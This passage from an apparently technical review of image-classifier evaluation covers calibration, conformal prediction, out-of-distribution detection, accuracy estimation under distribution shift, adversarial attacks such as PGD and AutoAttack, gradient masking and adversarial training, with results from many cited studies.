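The experimental evidence on neuron coverage is also unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result in its title. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage more directly in 2020 by generating images to raise it. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer faults, contained images that were less natural, and produced predictions concentrated on fewer classes.

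## Can mistakes be anticipated without labels?

Once a classifier is in use, its images usually arrive without labels, so nobody can count its mistakes directly. But the network gives the predicted class a softmax value, which researchers call its confidence, and low confidence may indicate a wrong answer. Operators use confidence and similar scores to decide which answers a person should check and to estimate accuracy on new images.

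### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images it classifies with 80% confidence, for example, it should get 80% right. If ŷ is the predicted class, y the correct class and p̂ the confidence, then

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p

Few images have exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 images.

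| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 100 | 40% | 35 | 35% | 5 points |
| 50–70% | 150 | 60% | 75 | 50% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 250 | 80% | 175 | 70% | 10 points |
| above 90% | 500 | 97% | 460 | 92% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images n_b in each bin b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

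The expected calibration error here is 0.10 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.50 × 5, or 7 points. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the classifier is overconfident.

The result depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. Narrow bins hold few images, so chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 50 images with 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap of about 4.5 points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared a group of ResNets and found that changing the number of bins could reverse whether the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated.

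### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Early neural networks were often well calibrated, but Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the deeper networks of their time were overconfident. ResNet-152 had an ECE of 5.5 points on ImageNet, and a 110-layer ResNet had one of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of very small images in 100 classes.

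The training penalty probably explains part of this. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the average penalty on test images rose because the network's probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks also had higher calibration errors, although the team did not claim to have shown the cause.

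Temperature scaling is a simple repair. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In the earlier example with logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "dog" from 86.7% to 66.5%. "Dog" still has the highest value, so accuracy does not change. The developer chooses the T that minimizes the penalty on labelled images kept out of training. This reduced ResNet-152's ECE from 5.5 to 1.9 points and the CIFAR-100 network's from 16.5 to 1.3 points.

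### Which networks are calibrated?

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models and found that the trend towards overconfidence had not continued. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. BiT, a family of large ResNets, was also better calibrated than older networks, but after temperature scaling the transformers had lower calibration error than BiT models of the same accuracy. Pre-training a BiT network on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million barely changed its ECE, so the team suspected that architecture explained much of the difference.

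Newer convolutional networks complicate this explanation. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested a ConvNeXt with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and found it underconfident, with an ECE of 9.4 points compared with 3.8 for a vision transformer. After temperature scaling, the ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6 points compared with 2.1. The study could not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but some newer training methods discourage high confidence. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network towards a softmax value slightly below 100% for the correct class.

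Calibration usually gets worse under distribution shift, because accuracy falls faster than confidence. If a network is underconfident, however, that can bring its accuracy closer to its confidence. Hekler and colleagues found that moving from the original ImageNet images to ImageNetV2 raised the ECE of the three older networks they tested by 1.6 to 5.1 points, but lowered that of ConvNeXt and two recent transformers by 2.2 to 3.7 points. These newer networks made more mistakes on the harder images, which brought their accuracy closer to their low confidence.

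A temperature chosen on familiar images can therefore worsen calibration on unfamiliar ones. On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet images, temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of EVA, a recent transformer, by 3.4 points. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

The ImageNet results do not carry over well to medicine. After fine-tuning on four sets of medical images, the two convolutional networks tested were better calibrated than the two transformers. On corrupted skin images, all four became less well calibrated, including ConvNeXt. Hekler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's resilience on ImageNet came from its training, not its architecture. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) reports a smaller comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images. A vision transformer did better than a ResNet at every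 brightness level on one measure, but on another, the better network depended on the brightness level.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for practical ways to improve calibration under shift. They trained 420 convolutional networks and transformers on eight tasks, including mammography and wildlife photographs. Networks that started from large pre-trained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks' outputs also helped. For a single network, adding a few unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the recalibration set helped most. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images, so a developer may have to choose between the two.

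### Leaving doubtful images to people

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and leaves the other images to a person. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. The 1,000 images in the calibration example give these results:

| Classifier answers if confidence is | Coverage | Mistakes | Selective risk |
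|---|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 50% | 40 of 500 | 8.0% |
| above 70% | 75% | 115 of 750 | 15.3% |
| above 50% | 90% | 190 of 900 | 21.1% |
| any value | 100% | 255 of 1,000 | 25.5% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. A perfect score would rank all 745 correct answers above all the wrong ones, and the risk would stay at zero up to 74.5% coverage. The area under the curve summarises how far a real score falls short, but it also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy. To compare scores fairly, researchers subtract the area a perfect ranking would give at the same accuracy, which leaves the excess area.

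Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which images to check. Squaring every confidence value would ruin the calibration but would not change the order of the images or the curve. A classifier with 74.5% confidence on every image would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but its confidence would not help the operator choose. Overall accuracy can also matter more than calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower overall cost unless the operator rejected more than about 70% of the images.

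Confidence is a simple score, but researchers have found it hard to beat. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to improve on it with a method called CANARY, which also uses the network's internal features (the values that enter its last layer). It works as follows:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. Confidence already reflects most of the information in those directions.
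2. For a new image, measure the distance from its remaining features to those of the 100th-nearest training image in the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence to percentiles, s_r and s_m, so that a high value of either suggests a correct answer.
4. Combine them as w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r, with the weight w chosen on ordinary validation images.

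The researchers tested five networks, including ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B4 and ConvNeXt-B, on 77 shifted test sets each. CANARY matched or beat plain confidence on excess area in 382 of the 385 cases, and the three losses were tiny. The gains were mostly small. The AUC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. It rose on average from 0.853 to 0.858 for ConvNeXt-B and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. ResNet-50 gained at most 0.0015 on each group of corruptions and 0.006 on artistic renditions. On ImageNet-A, which consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, its AUC was 0.554 with confidence alone and 0.556 with CANARY, little better than guessing.

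CANARY helped most where confidence was a poor predictor of mistakes, so a developer can use ordinary validation images to estimate how much it will help. It cannot detect a mistake if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. For example, it would probably miss an empty bird feeder classified as a hummingbird if the image's features matched those of the hummingbird training images.

### Conformal prediction

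Instead of one class with a confidence, conformal prediction gives a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated. In its simplest form, the developer does the following:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training, say 999.
2. Compute a score for each one, 1 − p_y, where p_y is the softmax value of the correct class. A high score means that the classifier gave the correct class little weight.
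3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate. With α = 0.1, this is the 900th-smallest score. Call it q.
4. For a new image, include every class k for which 1 − p_k ≤ q.

Suppose q is 0.85. The set then contains every class with a softmax value of at least 15%. An image with 86.7% for "dog", 11.7% for "wolf" and 1.6% for "cat" gets the set {dog}, while one with 50%, 40% and 10% gets {dog, wolf}. A poor classifier produces larger sets, but they still meet the guarantee:

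P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 999 images and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. If there are no ties, the new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct class.

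A new scanner or a change in the patients breaks the assumption, and actual coverage can then fall well below 90%. Wrong labels matter too, because the guarantee applies to the kind of label in the calibration set. If annotators often label domestic ferrets as black-footed ferrets, the prediction sets will reliably contain the wrong species.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over images. Suppose that 90% of a clinic's pictures come from its usual camera and 10% from an older one. If the prediction sets contain the correct class for 98% of the usual camera's pictures but only 18% of the older camera's, coverage still averages 90%. The clinic can calibrate separately for each camera, which gives each its own guarantee, but this requires enough labelled images from both. Calibrating separately for each ImageNet class, with only 50 validation images per class, could easily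 leave a class's actual coverage eight points away from the target.

The same approach does not extend to individual images. A particular photograph appears at most once in the calibration data, so the data cannot show how often the method would succeed on images exactly like it. Its label is also normally fixed, so a given set either contains the correct class or does not.

### Images from unknown classes

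An ImageNet classifier shown an X-ray will still assign it to one of its 1,000 classes. Out-of-distribution detection tries to reject such images by computing a score for each image and comparing it with a threshold. The score can be the classifier's softmax confidence, but softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which can be useful. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give the same softmax values as logits of 1, −1 and −3, although the lower logits may mean that the image resembles none of the classes. Some detectors therefore use the highest logit, and others measure how far the image's internal features are from those of the training images.

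No detector is consistently best. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on small images from at most 200 classes. With VGG-13, a small relative of VGG-16, scores based on softmax values were best at finding ordinary mistakes. Scores based on logits did best on unknown images similar to the training classes, and scores based on internal features did better on very different ones. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores measured how poorly the main directions of variation in the training features reconstruct a new image's features.

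Training changes how the detectors rank because it changes how the features are arranged. If the features of each class form a tight cluster, a large distance to the nearest cluster is a good sign that an image is unknown, but this distance is less informative when the clusters are looser. Architecture alone does not determine the ranking. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an earlier comparison of 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways, in which no detector was best for every training method.

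The choice of unknown images also affects the ranking. A benchmark of mostly house numbers and textures will favour different detectors from one of unfamiliar animals. Some test sets contain objects from the known classes, so a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them. The images in one set, NINCO, were inspected by hand to remove such cases.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work well on a network from the arrangement of its training features alone. Predictions learned from VGG-13 worked well on ResNet-18. On 47 ImageNet models, though, their shortlists of detectors were about as good as random ones of the same size. An operator would therefore have to test detectors on the actual network, with unknown images like those expected in use.

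A good detector of unknown classes can be poor at finding ordinary mistakes. Shin and Kim tested ViM, which uses internal features to detect unknown classes, on ConvNeXt-B. Its average AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.776, compared with 0.853 for plain confidence.

### Estimating accuracy on new images

An operator may want to know how accurate a classifier is on a whole batch of unlabelled images. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) first uses labelled validation images to find a threshold t such that

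share of validation images with confidence above t = validation accuracy

The estimated accuracy on the new batch is the share of its images with confidence above t. In the calibration example, accuracy is 74.5% and 75% of the images have a confidence above 70%, so t, the threshold that 74.5% of them exceed, is just over 70%. If only 60% of the new images exceed t, the estimated accuracy is 60%. The method works if a drop in accuracy comes with a matching drop in confidence.

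Another method measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When the accuracy of many networks on new images is linearly related to their accuracy on familiar images, their agreement often follows nearly the same line. The operator can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on new images. This fails when the networks make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers.

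*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of them image datasets. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order, about 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The table shows three of the better methods. The third, neighbourhood invariance, measures how often a network's answer stays the same when software slightly alters the image.

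| Test set | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 |
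| CheXpert, X-rays of women with disease | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

The high figures for ImageNetV2 are weak evidence that the methods are useful, because ordinary validation accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly there. The methods are least reliable in the cases where an operator most needs them. On Camelyon17, for example, ordinary accuracy also ranks models poorly, and choosing the network with the best agreement score would tend to select a worse one. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since a method could rank every model correctly and still overstate all their accuracies by 20 points.

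Some of the failures occur because networks rely on shortcuts. In one dataset of faces, most of the blond people in the training images are women. Networks trained on it tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence, so a method based on confidence counts these mistakes as correct answers. Yu and colleagues found no such failures when they tested the methods on single classes of another dataset, where the groups did not depend on a misleading cue.

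Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank networks without any images from the new source. Their score compares the network's outputs on pairs of familiar images:

score = 1 − (average squared difference within same-class pairs) / (average squared difference within different-class pairs)

A high score means a model's outputs depend mainly on the class and vary little with the background, lighting and other details. Across 27 ImageNet models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ObjectNet and at least 0.90 on four other shifted datasets. Much of this correlation reflects the models' ordinary accuracy, but correlations of 0.66 to 0.95 remained after controlling for it.

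The results on chest X-rays were less impressive. Here the score used pairs of X-rays from the same patient instead of same-class pairs. For 44 networks, its rank correlations on three outside collections were 0.84 to 0.86. The networks' AUC on labelled X-rays from the original source predicted their order slightly better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. On a fourth collection, which covered only pneumonia, the score's correlation was 0.31, but rose to 0.66 when the researchers computed the score for pneumonia alone. The score doesn't estimate accuracy, and because it uses only familiar images, it ranks the networks in the same order whether the new images show fog, sketches or another hospital's patients.

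### Why no method works for every shift

Any method that sees only unlabelled images must make an assumption about their labels. Suppose that two hospitals send exactly the same X-rays but define a disease differently, so a classifier is right on 90% of the images by one definition and 50% by the other. The images and the classifier's outputs are identical, so a method must give the same estimate e for both. If the true accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

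|e − a₁| + |e − a₂| ≥ |a₁ − a₂|

The two errors add up to at least 40 points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 20 points for one of the hospitals. More unlabelled images would not help.

The problem remains even if the definition never changes. Two labelling rules can agree on every familiar image and disagree on new ones, so labelled familiar images cannot be used to tell which rule is correct. ATC assumes that confidence keeps the same relationship to accuracy, and the agreement method assumes that networks don't start making the same mistakes. Either assumption may hold for a particular shift, but checking it requires labels from the new source. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen images from that source can be enough for a rough check, whatever the kind of shift.

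## How is error under adversarial perturbation measured?

Testers measure worst-case error by searching the perturbation ball around each test image for adversarial examples. A weak search can miss these examples and underestimate the error, and researchers have repeatedly relied on such searches and wrongly concluded that classifiers were robust.

### Why tiny changes can fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class l:

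minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change r, and every value in x + r must still be a valid pixel value. The problem could be solved only approximately, but the search found an adversarial example for every image tried. AlexNet labelled one set of altered photographs, including some of vehicles and buildings, as ostriches. Across 64 images, the typical change to a pixel value was less than 2 levels out of 255.

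Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. On small networks for reading handwritten digits, adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as large left it at roughly 50%. Adversarial examples made for one classifier also fooled others, whose error on them ranged from 2% to 87% in the digit experiments. Some examples fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker who doesn't have a network's weights can therefore train a substitute and use adversarial examples made for it against the original network.

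The discovery was puzzling, and one early guess was that deep networks are too irregular. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and if m is the average size of a weight, the score moves by

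ε · m · n

For an input of 150,528 values scaled from 0 to 1, a mean weight of 0.01 and an ε of 4/255, an attacker can change the score by up to 0.0157 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6. The margin between two logits is often only a few units. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by only about 0.06.

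Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an attack designed for linear functions also works on deep networks, which aren't linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the explanation that the attack works because these networks behave almost linearly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the straight path from an image to its adversarial example crossed more of them than a path in a random direction, so the network is not a single linear function over that distance. The pieces may still have similar slopes, in which case small changes would add up much as they do in a linear function.

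### Attacks as measuring tools

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what they know and what they want. The usual one lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 4/255 for ImageNet (an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 4/255) or 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Testers also assume that the attacker knows the network's weights (a white-box attack) and will accept any wrong answer. A black-box attacker can see only the network's outputs. Testers prefer the white-box assumption because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less.

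The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed takes a single step. If L is the training penalty for the correct label y, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the penalty rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the penalty. This takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

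The gradient is accurate only near the starting image, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it each time. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the change δ develops as follows:

δₜ₊₁ = proj( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ), y)) )

1. Start with a random change inside the perturbation ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the penalty.
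3. Bring the change back inside the ball (the "proj" in the formula). With an ε of 4/255, a pixel value that has moved by 5/255 returns to 4/255.
4. Repeat, often 20 to 100 times, and check whether the classifier now gives a wrong answer.

PGD can get stuck where no small step raises the penalty, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the ball. Testers therefore often restart it from several random points and count the image as an error if any run finds an adversarial example.

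### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right. An attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those, and a mathematical proof covers the whole ball for another 200. Neither method settles the remaining 300. Robust accuracy as measured by the attack is 50%, certified accuracy is 20%, and the true worst-case accuracy on these images lies somewhere between. In general,

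certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

A better attack can lower the measured accuracy under perturbation, and a better proof method can raise the certified accuracy, without any change to the classifier. Most published robustness figures are measured with attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true accuracy under perturbation.

The second inequality holds only if the attack stays inside the ball, and programming errors can break that condition. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack that was supposed to change pixel values by at most 8/255 but changed some by up to 160/255. When the limit was enforced, the defence kept some of its robustness.

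The more common error is to overestimate robustness by using a weak attack. Gradient-based attacks need a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A very small change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of four levels pushes some values across a rounding boundary, where they jump by 32. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

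The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which defences obscure gradients. Some, like the rounding defence, include a step with no usable gradient. Others add randomness, which changes the gradient on every run, so attackers average it over many runs. A third group passes the image through a network repeatedly, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

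*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference that were supposedly secure against white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper presented attacks designed to get around each kind of obfuscation.

Researchers later began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of how a particular defence works, but these tests could still miss attacks that succeeded. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

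Gradient masking has some well-known warning signs. A strong one, given in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, although the white-box attacker knows more. Another is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the five signs researchers usually check miss some cases of masking, especially in defences that inject random noise.

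Language models may eventually do some of the work of attacking defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether models could break published defences without help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a lot since early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

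### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Defences were hard to compare when every team chose its own attack. AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the usual training loss, and the other maximises a loss based on a rescaled margin. The third attack searches for the nearest adversarial example. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

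The rescaled margin guards against a simple form of gradient masking. If a developer multiplies all of a network's logits by 1,000, the network's answers stay the same, but its confidence gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the penalty to zero. Dividing the margin by the gap between other logits cancels the multiplication. The Square attack still works when gradients are missing.

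An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under each of AutoAttack's four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) gives an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the network classifies 46 correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct (58%). The first AutoAttack component leaves 27, and the second causes one more error, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%.

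RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers. According to its conference abstract, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported in almost all cases. To make the results more trustworthy, the leaderboard generally excludes defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each network.

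Rankings can change when someone finds a better attack. The MeanSparse method suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for a large CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse and describes it as the most robust in the collection. RobustBench's table lists it at 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of a network with the same architecture but without MeanSparse. The lower figure is the safer estimate, because a valid attack can only reveal mistakes the network already makes.

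Testing at more than one ε is another check. If ε is 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack that still fails at that size must be faulty. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a test at one fixed ε can confuse a failed attack with a robust network. AttackBench, from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores the attacks themselves. It plots robust accuracy against ε for each attack and measures how far that curve lies above the one obtained by combining all the attacks. The combined curve is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because every attack may miss the same adversarial examples.

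Mistakes of this kind keep appearing in newer types of network. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* found that vanishing gradients had led researchers to considerably overestimate the robustness of spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average penalty. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst penalty in each image's ball:

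min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in the ball of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. As the weights change, old adversarial examples stop working, so the developer has to attack the current network at every training step. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low penalty on the attacked training images doesn't prove that the network is robust.

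In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such examples. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, which again shows how different random changes are from deliberate ones.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using one-step attacks. The networks learned to resist these attacks but not stronger ones. Some were more accurate on adversarial images than on unaltered ones, because the attack uses the correct label to construct the image and leaves a label-dependent pattern that the networks had learned to recognise. Developers now usually train with projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, which make such patterns harder to exploit.

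Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. An ordinary ResNet-50 on RobustBench classifies 76.5% of ImageNet images correctly, but AutoAttack with an ε of 4/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 there is 35.0% accurate under attack but only 64.0% accurate on unaltered images. Training against larger perturbations can reduce accuracy on unaltered images further. With an ε of 16/255, *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports losses of 25, 22 and 20 percentage points for ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers.

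Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because many of the ordinary networks were trained with older methods, and newer methods have made ordinary networks more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple case in which it is. Suppose that one strong feature of an image agrees with the correct label with probability p, and that small changes cannot affect it. Many faint features each agree with the label only slightly more often than chance. A classifier that averages the faint features can be almost perfect, but an attacker can shift them all a little and reverse the average. If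 the classifier's error on unaltered images is at most e, its worst-case accuracy is at most

e · p / (1 − p)

When p is 95%, a classifier with an ordinary error of 1% can have a worst-case accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so in this case robustness requires giving up a few points of ordinary accuracy.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that images from different classes in standard datasets are usually more than 2ε apart, so the ε-balls around them don't overlap. Some function could therefore classify all those images correctly throughout their balls. But training may not be able to find such a function, and it might still be wrong on new images.

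Experiments suggest that the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack is a practical one rather than a fixed limit. Larger networks with more training data have improved on both measures, but ordinary training still gives higher accuracy on unaltered images for most architectures. Combining two networks can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary ConvNeXt and a robust transformer, reaches 81.5% on unaltered ImageNet images and 58.5% under attack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for a robust transformer of the same kind on its own.

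### How robust are today's networks?

The table gives ImageNet results under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The figures for ViT-g come from Wang and colleagues, those for VGG-13 from *EasyRobust* (2025), and the rest from Croce and colleagues.

| Network | Type | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g | transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 78.6% | 59.7% |
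| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | convolutional | 68.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| VGG-13 | convolutional | 49.1% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | convolutional | 76.5% | 0.0% |

ConvNeXt-L is among the most robust convolutional networks, but AutoAttack still finds an adversarial example for a quarter of the images the network classifies correctly. A modified version has slightly higher accuracy under attack, 59.4%, when its input images are 320 × 320 pixels instead of 224 × 224.

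These robust accuracies come from 5,000 validation images, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points for ConvNeXt-L. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 42.2% for an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on a different sample of 1,000 images. The margin for that smaller sample is about ±3 points, so the two ConvNeXt-L results are consistent.

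On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the best network on RobustBench is a convolutional WideResNet with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.7% under attack.

### What more scale buys

Depth seems to matter more for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that robust accuracy on ImageNet kept rising as ResNets grew to 638 layers, well beyond the depth at which ordinary accuracy levels off.

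Wang and colleagues went much further by increasing network size, data and training length together. To limit the computation needed, they first trained on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. Their largest network, the ViT-g in the table, has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned web images. It used about 12 times the computation of the previous record holder and raised the record by 11.4 points. The team estimates that the same training without the shortcuts would have needed about 20 times more computation.

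With the same number of training steps, replacing ImageNet-1k with the more varied full ImageNet raised a smaller transformer's robust accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points. ViT-g was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but its robustness extended to ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2, under which it scored 70.4%, compared with 47.0% for a large ConvNeXt.

Convolutional networks gained less from this approach. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone, a ConvNeXt had 54.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 52.5% for a transformer of similar size. With 400 million additional web images and larger networks, the transformer had 62.2% accuracy and the ConvNeXt 58.5%. Wang and colleagues developed the training method on transformers, so a method designed for ConvNeXt might narrow the gap.

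The amount of training data does not by itself determine robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested networks of several designs, not only adversarially trained ones. On altered images from ImageNet-C, attacks succeeded 9.6% to 28.3% of the time against four networks trained on 142 million images, and 15.4% to 37.5% of the time against five trained on 2 billion. ImageNet-C's corruptions are not aimed at any particular network, so they are a less severe test than PGD.

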